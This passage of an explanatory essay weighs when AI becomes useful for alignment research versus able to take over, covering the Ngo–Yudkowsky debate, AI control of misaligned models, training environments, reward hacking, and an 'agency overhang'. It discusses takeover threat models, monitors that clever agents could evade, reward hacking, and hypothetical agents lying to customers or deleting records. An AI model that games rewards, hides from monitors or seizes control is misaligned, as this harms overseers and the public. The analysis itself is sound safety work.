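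Yudkowsky questioned whether an AI that answers questions is really different from an agent, since somebody only has to act on its plans. He also asked which limited set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring "dangerously generalizing internal engines". Ngo's three cases concern whether skill can be separated from agency. They do not answer Yudkowsky's second question, because they do not show whether the skills an AI can have without agency are the ones people need.

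Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised the debate in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) and wished it had focused more on whether AI that is not yet frightening could do better alignment research than people. He agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences, and that developers will build AI that makes such plans. But he expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, AI may do increasingly useful research for a long time without being able to take over, and partial safeguards could extend that period.

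### How much alignment work weaker AI can do

By 2025, having AI do much of the alignment research had become a common plan, and its critics had added to Yudkowsky's argument. They thought that an AI good enough to solve alignment would also work out that its own goals differed from its developers'. All instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities. An AI would never finish anything if it asked a person about every one, so it would have to judge which were important enough to ask about. If it could do that well, it could probably notice conflicts among its own aims, especially while doing the equivalent of years of research into what motivates AI systems.

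The critics also expected developers to go straight past any level of ability at which AI was useful but safe. This is more likely if each improvement is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening and closing thresholds are half a doubling of the time horizon apart, and that each new model has twice the horizon of the one before. A developer would then have an even chance of getting a model inside the window. It could train a weaker model to land there, but it might not want to while rivals were racing ahead.

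Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with the critics on several points and questioned their assumption that the AI would have misaligned goals. He thought that developers might avoid such goals with dedicated effort, or possibly even without it. The critics replied that if anyone knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, nobody would need an AI to solve alignment.

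Greenblatt answered that some AI systems may be much easier to align than others. People need to align only an AI that is just capable enough to take over safety research, and that AI could then work on aligning vastly superhuman ones. It would have to avoid scheming and really try to do what people intended, including on open-ended work that is hard to check. This was less than the critics had thought he was asking for, because the AI would not have to share all human values and keep them after long reflection. The critics still doubted that people could build such an AI, since nobody knows how to give even a weak AI specific goals.

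He also thought that weaker AI could do a great deal of useful work without automating the whole field. It could help human researchers prepare the next, more capable systems, and it might also help people gain time. Under this approach, the AI could know that it is misaligned. Researchers who work on controlling AI hope to get useful work even from such a system by monitoring it and limiting what it can do.

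Greenblatt accepted that if people handed all safety research over to an AI, it would be able to take over, almost by definition. A full handover therefore belongs to Carlsmith's "spicy zone", whereas AI can give partial help inside the window. How much that help achieves depends on what sort of problem alignment is. If alignment consists of thousands of manageable problems, extra labour will steadily reduce the difficulty. If it depends on a few breakthroughs that only a genius could make, weaker AI may solve the easier problems but not the decisive ones.

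### The evidence from 2026

AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and nobody lost control of the AI. This doesn't show that Ngo was right, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for such a proof in his 2021 comment on Ngo's document. He was "not so fine" with the idea that, before any catastrophe, an AI might design nanomachinery that factories made of protein could build. He considered this a different kind of problem because nanomachinery, unlike a proof, could be used for a pivotal act.

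The form of the proof also fits the exception that Yudkowsky made for theorems. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released computer code and no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could still confirm that the proof was correct without understanding it or trusting Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. They then exported the raw proof to an inert file, where malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere, and ran several checking programs on it. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Safety research rarely produces results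 that people can check this thoroughly.

In another respect the proof looks less like the work of the shallow mind that Yudkowsky imagined. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and produced dozens of astonishing steps. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Ngo had told Yudkowsky that he was imagining a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do, and the proof sounds closer to the work of that kind of mind. Still, we can't tell from a brilliant result alone whether the system found it through deep understanding or through a vast stock of shallower patterns.

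Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but shows that the process works. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2021, because a warning comes before the disaster. His concern was that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI. Alignment is much harder to test, so the same methods could bring the closing threshold nearer without helping much with alignment research, which is what people most want to do inside the window.

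*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) gives the opposite reading. Snider argues that AI became superhuman at research before it gained broad autonomy in the real world, and that this is evidence that the window exists. He attributes the order to luck, because developers had been training their models for autonomy as well. He suggests that an AI that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might be able to do something similar for the billions of features inside neural networks, which researchers study to learn how AI systems work.

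If research and autonomy were as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue cars, they should have arrived together. They didn't, which is some evidence for Ngo, but the two are hard to tell apart, which weakens that evidence. One reader asked Snider what he meant by broad autonomy and how research differed from it. Snider also writes that people can leave Claude working unsupervised on a computer for weeks, which already requires a good deal of agency.

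An earlier attempt on the same problem shows how much agency this kind of mathematics can involve. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two developed the key ideas, 13 fed them suggestions, 13 more checked the arguments, and 30 looked for new ideas without success. The copies also searched for counterexamples and downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already made the discovery. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going".

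Claude didn't prove the hypothesis on that occasion, but it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis is that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. To get there it divided up the work, recovered from failure and checked its own results, as a person running a long project has to do. However, nobody was trying to stop it and it could check its answer mathematically, and an AI attempting a takeover would have neither advantage.

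Another of Snider's readers argued that the good news depends on how hard alignment is. If it is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, AI may soon solve it. If it is much harder, the same AI could be excellent at helping to build more capable AI but still be far from any lasting progress on alignment. In terms of the thresholds, AI that is superhuman at mathematics would then have opened the window for mathematicians but not for safety researchers.

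Ngo's wider forecast is a better test than any single theorem. He expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research while it was still far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky told him that an AI trained to be sufficiently superhuman at almost anything would be liable to generalise to taking over the world, and that this would plausibly happen later with theorems than with profitable work. Superhuman theorem-proving therefore fits Yudkowsky's view much more easily than the rest of Ngo's forecast does.

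In mathematics, the forecast has come true very quickly. Williams dates the first solution of a fairly famous problem by a language model to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released hundreds of results on a single day. Williams counts 706, Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, and Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, as Torres reports. Most of these took only one prompt, according to Quanta, whereas the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance. So at least some research-level mathematics no longer requires human guidance.

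Anthropic reports that Claude found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This is the kind of scientific work in which Ngo expected AI to surpass people. Unlike a proof about prime numbers, it can be both useful and dangerous, because finding a flaw helps designers but would also help an attacker.

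The Riemann proof is some evidence that AI can program well, since Williams thinks its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. But Lean rejects any faulty step, so a system can correct its mistakes as it goes, whereas much ordinary software has requirements that nobody has written down. Much white-collar work is even harder to check. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so AI could prove great theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Ngo would then be right that skill can come without agency, but an AI with only that kind of skill would be of limited help with alignment.

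Experimental sciences such as biology are a more demanding test, because they involve forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments to decide between them, which Yudkowsky singled out as dangerous. If AI did superhuman experimental science for several years and still could not take control, that would be strong evidence against his view. A shorter period would not be, because he told Ngo in 2021 that he expected up to five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone gave it more computing power.

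## Ways of training agentic AI and the window each would leave

How much agency an AI gains along with its skill depends on what its training rewards. In his document for the 2021 debate, Ngo listed three kinds of training that he expected to contribute to AGI: self-supervised training, task-based reinforcement learning and open-ended reinforcement learning. Developers can combine all three, but the length of the window depends on which one supplies most of the system's ability. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks the most dangerous AI will come instead from a learning algorithm like the brain's, which he expects someone to discover. He thinks such an algorithm would leave almost no window.

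### Self-supervised training

Self-supervised training only corrects a model's predictions and doesn't reward the model for changing anything in the world. A model learning to predict chess commentary does equally well whether White wins or loses, as long as it predicts the next word correctly.

Ngo thought this could still take AI a long way, because to memorise more and more patterns, a model has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the model gradually builds a picture of how the world works. Ngo admitted that he had come round to this view only after OpenAI's GPT models succeeded. Yudkowsky agreed about the abstraction but doubted that a system built like GPT could keep going until it generalised as deeply as people, who need far fewer examples.

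Besides picking up some agency from text about people's plans, a model trained in this way might learn to aim at an outcome. Ngo later suggested that a language model could predict text better by representing an outcome, such as a coherent paragraph about the rules of baseball, and choosing words that lead to it. But that aim extends only to the end of the paragraph. Text also contains few complete records of long projects. A published proof leaves out the weeks of failed attempts, and a company's annual report leaves out most of the meetings.

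The window might therefore be long, but people might not be able to do much with it. Byrnes argues that imitating human text can't take a model beyond what humans already know. A model could be superhuman in breadth, since nobody has read as much, without being better than the best specialist at anything. There might then be no window for work that goes beyond existing knowledge.

### Task-based reinforcement learning

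Task-based reinforcement learning rewards success at bounded tasks. Ngo expected people to do the scoring, perhaps with the help of iterated amplification. In that proposal, a person splits a hard task into parts, has copies of an AI help with each, and uses the combined result to train the next AI. Yudkowsky thought iterated amplification was unlikely to exist before the world ended, and he didn't think human feedback made much difference. He could accept a version of Ngo's idea, but only because the tasks were bounded.

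In practice, software now does most of the scoring. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain, for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers how this training works. The model practises in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a rental website, where it can take a fixed range of actions. Each task has an instruction and a grader. On the rental site, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks the answer.

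The model attempts the same task many times, and the algorithm reinforces whatever set the better attempts apart from the worse ones. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing, because no attempt was better than another. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time.

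This limits how quickly a model can move on to longer tasks. A model that never completes a year-long project can't learn to run one from a score given only at the end. Developers have to start with tasks at the edge of the model's ability and lengthen them as it improves, or give partial credit along the way.

Task-based training produces agency as a by-product, because the habits that help a model finish a bounded task are also useful in longer plans. But the model isn't rewarded for continuing a plan after the task ends. It could therefore become superhuman at any task with a checkable result while still failing at plans that last more than a few days, which would leave a long and useful window. Ngo expected task-based training to change the strategic situation considerably before the more dangerous kind of training became practical.

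### Open-ended reinforcement learning

Open-ended reinforcement learning rewards an AI for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Suppose a developer puts an AI in charge of a simulated company for ten years and rewards it based on the company's final value. To score well, the AI has to accumulate money, outmanoeuvre competitors, win people over and protect its plans from anyone who might disrupt them. A takeover requires much the same abilities. This training builds agency directly, so an AI that became superhuman mainly through it might be able to take control almost as soon as it was useful.

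Ngo expected most of the danger to come from this kind of training, but he thought a disaster was a long way off. His reasons were that real-world feedback on long-term goals is very slow and that artificial environments rich enough to replace it would be hard to create.

Feedback could be slow when training episodes are long. A year has 8,760 hours, so one copy of a model can complete 8,760 hour-long episodes in a year but only 12 month-long ones. The developer can get more episodes by running copies in parallel. With 730 copies, it gets 8,760 month-long episodes a year, and with 10,000 it gets 120,000.

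However, running more copies doesn't shorten a month-long episode. If the developer starts all the copies together and waits for their scores before each update, it can update the model 12 times a year with month-long episodes and 8,760 times with hour-long ones. It could start some copies every day to get daily results, but each result would come from an episode begun a month earlier by a version of the model that training had since changed. It could also reward intermediate milestones, but somebody would have to know which milestones lead to the goal, and the model might learn to reach the milestones without reaching the goal.

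Long episodes are also expensive. If a model succeeds at a month-long task once in 64 attempts, the developer pays for more than five years of running time for each success.

A simulation could avoid the problem of slow feedback, because simulated time can run faster than real time. If a simulated month passes in an hour, the developer can again run 8,760 rounds a year. Ngo's two reasons therefore depend on each other, since slow feedback delays open-ended training only until somebody can build a good enough simulation of the world. Some parts of the world are much easier to simulate than others. Software can generate a month of routine invoices in seconds, but nobody knows how to simulate reliably how a regulator or a rival would respond to something new.

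Yudkowsky didn't expect the environments to be much of a bottleneck. He thought making them harder would take far less effort than making an AI that could cope with them, because posing a problem is generally easier than solving it. For instance, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from the product may be practically impossible. He agreed that danger from open-ended training was "years, plural" away at the 2021 rate of progress, but added that people tend to keep saying such things until the event happens.

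His argument works best when difficulty is all that the training needs. In Go, the rules are short and an AI that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. But an environment can be extremely difficult and still teach an AI nothing about running a company. To teach that, the simulated customers and competitors have to react roughly as real ones would, or the AI will only become good at the simulation.

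### The business of building environments

Developers have since spent enough on training environments to partly test this disagreement. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A copy of a website cost around $20,000, though one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Greenblatt calculated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, September 2025) that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000.

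The people who built environments had more trouble with quality than with thinking of tasks. Their main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program may look through the project's later history and copy the fix. One researcher complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. One founder said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work was hard.

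It is often easy to pose a hard problem, but much harder to pose one that software can grade correctly. Yudkowsky's comparison with one-way problems doesn't cover this difficulty. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. A sales report has no such test, and making a grader that rewards only good reports takes many rounds of revision.

Investors and AI companies kept putting money into environments throughout 2026. The startup Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The same week, Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts, bought the environment builder Deeptune, according to Riley (2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that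 trains coding agents (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). According to 新浪网 (2026, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*), Google had completed the deal by September and one of Mechanize's founders had moved to Google DeepMind.

The tasks were also getting longer. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) describes how Mechanize puts agents into simulated software jobs, where they add features, deploy programs and debug unfamiliar code. In May 2026 the company introduced a test in which an agent has 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. In October the startup Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs and workplaces for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

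This work is moving towards open-ended training but hasn't clearly reached it. The console task is long, but it has an end and a result that software can test. A simulated office could be closer to what Ngo feared, depending on how long the agent had to keep the job and what earned the reward. Rewarding the agent for clearing today's inbox would still give it a bounded task, but rewarding it for its standing in the company after five simulated years would give it a reason to learn office politics.

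Greenblatt expected better training environments to mostly continue the existing trend in AI progress, not cause a sudden jump in ability. He argued that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that this was already part of the reason AI was advancing so quickly. He was responding to people who had argued in 2025 that companies had so far trained on poor environments, and that AI would improve much faster once they had good ones.

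He allowed that progress might speed up if AI built its own environments, because better models would then produce better training, which would produce better models. He guessed that engineers took a few days to make a new class of good environments, so AI would first need to be reliable at tasks of about 24 hours, perhaps in three years. Until then, he expected AI to give people gradually more help with building environments.

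By August 2026 developers were using huge amounts of AI labour to build environments, Greenblatt said in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said models were good at this work once they had some idea of what to make. He thought environments had improved since 2024 mainly because people understood better which ones to build. Patel credited human experts, whose judgement the environments capture, and pointed to the price Google was paying for Mechanize.

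Greenblatt answered that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, so the data probably isn't what drives progress. Patel compared data to oil, which accounts for about 1.5% of the economy, though the economy would halt without it. The comparison shows that something cheap can be essential, but a shortage of data is what would delay open-ended training, and the comparison gives no evidence that developers face one.

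For bounded tasks, Yudkowsky's prediction has held up fairly well, because environments have been troublesome to make but still much cheaper than the computing power used to train on them. The longest tasks remain a problem. Patel's examples are running a successful business and negotiating a trade deal, neither of which fits easily into self-contained software.

### From short tasks to long ones

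Developers may not need open-ended training if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. They could then train an AI on cheap exercises that last a few hours and get one that can pursue a plan for a year. Task-based training would then leave a much shorter window than Ngo expected, and people might not realize how short it was because no one would have trained the AI for long projects.

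Greenblatt discussed this with readers under a post in which he argued that AI systems know a lot but are not yet very "smart". He borrowed psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and practised skills, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work things out in an unfamiliar situation. He thinks people overestimate AI's fluid intelligence because it has so much crystallised intelligence.

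One reader thought the training data was a simpler explanation. A model predicts the next piece of text about ten trillion times, then practises on something like ten million puzzles, bugs and other short tasks. Nothing in this training requires it to learn and adapt over several days, so it isn't surprising that it does badly at tasks that do, such as rebuilding a video game or doing original research.

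Greenblatt partly agreed. But he imagined people trained only on varied, hard school projects of about eight hours each. He thought they would struggle at first with a year-long project, but would probably work out how to do it without further training. The reader disagreed. The reader had taught philosophy to college students who had only ever written three-paragraph essays, and they had trouble with long, serious writing. In the reader's experience, people who do research projects well have usually done a few of similar length before.

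Greenblatt and the reader mostly agreed by the end. Both thought people need only a few examples of a long task, and the reader attributed this to how efficiently people learn in general. Greenblatt added that a person can also learn from a long task while doing it. AI can do this too, but it needs far too many examples to benefit much. Another participant argued that people start with an advantage because evolution had already selected their ancestors for carrying out long plans.

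The length of the window depends heavily on how many examples the AI needs. If an AI that was good at eight-hour tasks could learn to do month-long projects from five examples, a developer could provide those in a month by running five copies. If it needed a hundred thousand, along with many rounds of correction, slow feedback would be a serious obstacle. One participant thought AI might compensate for its inefficient learning by generating its own practice tasks for whatever it was stuck on, which it could not yet do.

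Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took the demand for training environments as evidence that skills do not carry over well. Developers were paying to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this practice was pointless if models would soon learn on the job as people do, without having to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use, and that AGI was not close if they would not.

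He illustrated this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and most jobs involve a hundred such small judgements, which change from day to day. Nobody will build a training programme for each of them. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

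The argument from spending is weaker than it looks, because a company could expect AI to learn on the job within a few years and still pay for Excel practice so that it has something useful to sell now. Patel considered a related reply, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of an AI learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and other common tools. His objection that it doesn't help with what is particular to one company is harder to answer.

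When the two men debated this in August 2026, Greenblatt argued that models don't need practice at the exact job. He thought that a random sample of the environments used to train Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, would look very different from the work people give it, and that the skills carry over anyway. In his view, a developer could train an AI in a huge variety of environments where it had to learn quickly from limited feedback and where its mistakes had lasting consequences. The AI would learn how to work out what a new situation required. It could then start at a chip manufacturer knowing little about the company and learn the work on the job.

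Patel doubted that general ability would be enough, because a brilliant college graduate put in charge of negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asked how long the graduate had to learn. He thought someone who was good at picking up new subjects, and had time to practise and talk to people, would do a pretty good job, because most fields are fairly shallow.

Greenblatt's best evidence came from programming. He estimated that a model could understand a large, unfamiliar codebase in an hour as well as a person could after a few weeks. After that its understanding levelled off, and it couldn't match somebody who had worked on the code for two years. Models from a year or two earlier had levelled off at what a person would understand after about a day. He also said that models had become much better at hard-to-score tasks, such as writing essays, but were still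 worse than professionals at some of them.

These are Greenblatt's impressions, not measurements. Developers were also lengthening the training tasks at the time, so models may have improved at longer work because they had practised it. For the same reason, Claude's long, coordinated attempt on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how much of the ability came from shorter exercises. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one of them only on tasks under an hour, and comparing their performance on tasks lasting a week.

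Patel called the extent of this transfer an open empirical question. He was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but wanted to know whether that ability would ever extend to persuading a president or making Google more profitable.

Greenblatt argued that AI could transform the world through research and engineering alone, even if it remained poor at politics. AI systems that were extremely good at designing chips, building factories and operating robots might end up building most of the economy in ways people no longer understood. Patel compared this to someone arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns, who would not need to be good at parliamentary debate. Software or physical tests can score much of this research and engineering, so task-based training could in principle teach it. In that case, the window might close even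 if AI never learned the long-term, social planning that Ngo associated with open-ended training.

### A brain-like learning algorithm

Byrnes thinks all this effort to build environments is a sign that developers are using the wrong method. In 2025 he argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and GPT, could never start a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, however much training they received. Since people can do this, he concluded that there must be a better learning algorithm and that human brains already use it.

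In his view, the example is mostly the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome. With no change to this design, people have gone from hunting on the savannah to building rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, though researchers have proposed dozens of theories.

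An AI of this kind would learn from its own experience instead of starting by imitating human text. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that started from nothing and got better at games by playing against itself. The AI's reward would serve the same purpose as built-in motives such as curiosity in people, and it would learn the rest. It would keep learning after its developers released it. It would learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person would, without a special training environment. It would be an agent from the start, because it would learn everything by acting, seeing what happens and trying again.

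Byrnes expects almost no window because a brain-like AI would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. Language models are useful early because they begin with a large store of human knowledge, but a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, and few people would pay attention until it could do something that language models could not. By then it would have most of what it needed to surpass people. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years of calendar time, and that it might even happen in a single training run.

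He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI as capable as a person, which would let tens of thousands of groups around the world build superintelligence. Countermeasures that depend on watching a few giant data centres would then achieve little, so the closing threshold would be low as well. An AI able to help with alignment research could more easily invent superintelligence, because that would need only a little more work of a familiar kind.

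Greenblatt replied that a new method would still take time to pass through the range of human ability. Somebody will have a worse version before anyone has the complete algorithm. That version might need a thousand times the computing power of a human brain to match the best experts, yet already be better than people at particular tasks. Developers would probably combine it with language models, which would make its arrival more gradual. He expects that, more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

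Greenblatt tested this against the history of Go, where programs took many years to get from the level of a competent player to beyond the best. He estimated that with AlphaZero's method, a tenfold increase in computing power improved play by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ in ability. He calculated that going from a skilled player to one far better than any human would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI more generally, he expects slower progress near the top, about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase. At that rate, an AI as good as the best human would need roughly 300 times as much computing power to get three standard deviations further ahead.

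Another participant added that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements. Researchers might discover them one by one and see gradual progress. But people can copy a machine in a different order from the one in which it developed. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, yet someone who takes a finished engine apart and copies the pieces may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly argued that a brain-like AI that lacked an essential part would perform worse than a language model, so nobody would find it useful or alarming.

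Byrnes suggested that language models might be like the older Go programs, which were quite good before AlphaGo and its successors overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison favours his view, because it implies that language models will already be doing a large share of human work when the new method arrives, and that it will then need a year or two and enormous computing power to surpass people.

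The events of 2026 cast doubt on part of Byrnes's forecast. He expected language models to remain useful research tools, like search engines or programming software, and never to become autonomous researchers. OpenAI's October results showed that they have gone well beyond that in mathematics. He had also given the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had spotted. The proof Alpöge and Claude found is enormously long, although a shorter one may exist.

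None of this rules out a much more efficient algorithm, and AI that is good at research could help find it sooner. If Greenblatt is right, the first version will need so much hardware that only a few organisations can run it. Monitoring large data centres could then keep the window open until the method became cheap enough for everyone else.

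## When skill comes first and agency later

A model with a lot of skill and little agency could be closer to being able to take control than it seems, because the missing agency could be quick to add. *The Agency Overhang*, a post written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, named this gap between skill and agency. GPT-4 was already better than people at some short tasks, but it had little ability to carry out plans with many steps, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. The post warns that such a model could go from relatively harmless to extremely dangerous within weeks or months, or even suddenly during a training run, and that people might not realise how fast this could happen.

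Either training or a scaffold could supply the missing agency. Programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which had just appeared, let GPT-4 write its own next prompt, save notes and judge whether its last step had worked. Within a day of AutoGPT's release, someone had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible.

Scaffolds are cheap to build and usually work with any model, so people can put a stronger model into an existing scaffold as soon as the model comes out. The post concludes that testing a model by itself can't guarantee its safety, because the same model might be dangerous inside a better scaffold. A model good at programming might even improve its own scaffold, becoming more capable without a large data centre. People were already trying this with AutoGPT, though the post argues that little was likely to come of it at the time, because AI was still far worse at programming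 than people.

An overhang makes it hard to judge how much of the window is left. If AI already has the skill for a takeover and lacks only agency, it is still well short of the threshold at which the window closes. But if one new training method could supply most of the missing agency in a few months, a forecaster who assumed that agency would keep growing at its past rate might expect the window to stay open for years when it could close much sooner.

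### Length and warning

A longer window can give less warning before it closes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents start causing accidents everybody notices when their agency reaches level 4, and that AI could take control at level 12.

On route A, developers raise agency by one level every three months, so the window closes after three years. After one year, agents begin to cause accidents, such as deleting a company's records or lying to a customer to complete a sale. People then have two years to learn from these failures before any agent can take over.

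On route B, developers withhold agency for four years and then raise it from zero to 12 in three months. The window lasts four years and three months, 15 months longer than on route A. But agents pass level 4 only one month after developers start adding agency, so people have two months between the first accidents and the end of the window.

If it takes six months to investigate a failure, design a remedy and check that it works, people can do this four times on route A but can't finish once on route B.

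The extra time on route B could still be valuable. AI without agency could look for flaws in software or help researchers with mathematics, and some of that work would strengthen countermeasures. But nobody could test the countermeasures on capable agents, because none would exist. The example may also make route B look better than it is, since skill would keep rising during the four years and a more skilled AI might need less agency to take over.

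Weak agents' failures are a useful warning only if people act on it and if strong agents fail in similar ways. A monitoring program might catch every clumsy agent and still miss the first one skilled enough to hide what it is doing. *The Agency Overhang* acknowledges a similar problem with studying goals, which are probably much easier to understand in a moderately intelligent agent than in a very intelligent one.

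### Whether to build weak agents early

Unless developers withhold agency permanently, as some researchers propose, they have to decide when to add it. In October 2024, Anthropic announced a Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. The announcement, *Developing a computer use model*, explains why the company preferred to add this ability early. Anthropic thought computer use mainly made it easier for the model to apply skills it already had. Later models might be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, so Anthropic judged it better to deal with the safety problems of computer use before then.

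One such problem was prompt injection, in which a model follows malicious instructions in a web page or document instead of its user's instructions. Developers could study this while the agent was still weak. At the time, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use test on which people generally score 70–75%.

The same announcement contains some evidence for an overhang. Anthropic had trained Claude to use only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the ability carried over to other software. Claude could turn a request into a series of steps, and sometimes corrected itself and tried again when it hit an obstacle. A little training had brought out a general ability, though the low OSWorld score shows it was still far from reliable.

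Another argument for starting early is economic. If few people work on agents, many easy improvements remain undiscovered, and they may all arrive together once investors become interested. Early work would leave fewer to find later. Suppose it brought the first useful agents six months sooner, while AI was weak, but slowed later progress enough to add three months when AI was much stronger. That would be worthwhile if a month of safety research at the later stage was worth more than two at the earlier one, which is plausible because researchers would have more relevant systems to study. But nobody knows how much time early work would add later.

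*The Agency Overhang* accepts that researchers need to study agents but rejects hurrying to build capable ones. Its main recommendation is to stop training more powerful language models, because each one adds skill and so increases the overhang. During the pause, researchers would try to understand existing models and start experiments on agency with a model as weak as GPT-3. They would study how its goals formed and how different kinds of training changed them. If they could show that they understood such models and could train them safely, they would move slowly on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. They would not publish what they learned about making agents more capable, and AI companies would stop customers from fine-tuning models for agency.

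This plan tries to provide the warning of route A without letting skill rise in the meantime. A serious weakness, which follows from the post's own account of scaffolds, is that a pause in large training runs leaves the existing overhang in place. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could go on improving scaffolds for it at little cost. Developers would therefore also have to restrict how people used existing models. They could do this for models on their own servers, but not for models whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) anyone can download.

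A pause might also reveal abilities nobody had noticed. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) that companies move on to the next model before finding out what the current one can do. If they stopped, people would have years to experiment with the same model, and its abilities might keep growing without any new large training run. Alfour hoped governments could by then withdraw a model if necessary. One reader pointed out that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights have been released.

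It is also unclear how much researchers would learn from weak agents. GPT-3 may not be coherent enough to have goals worth studying, and experiments on AutoGPT might reveal little about agents that learn to plan through reinforcement learning. AutoGPT keeps much of its plan in notes that a person can read, whereas a trained agent can do more of its planning inside the neural network. To get early warning of how trained agents fail, researchers would have to train some of them.

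Developers did not pause, and they went on to train increasingly capable models as agents. We can now see how much latent agency the models had.

### METR's study of GPT-4

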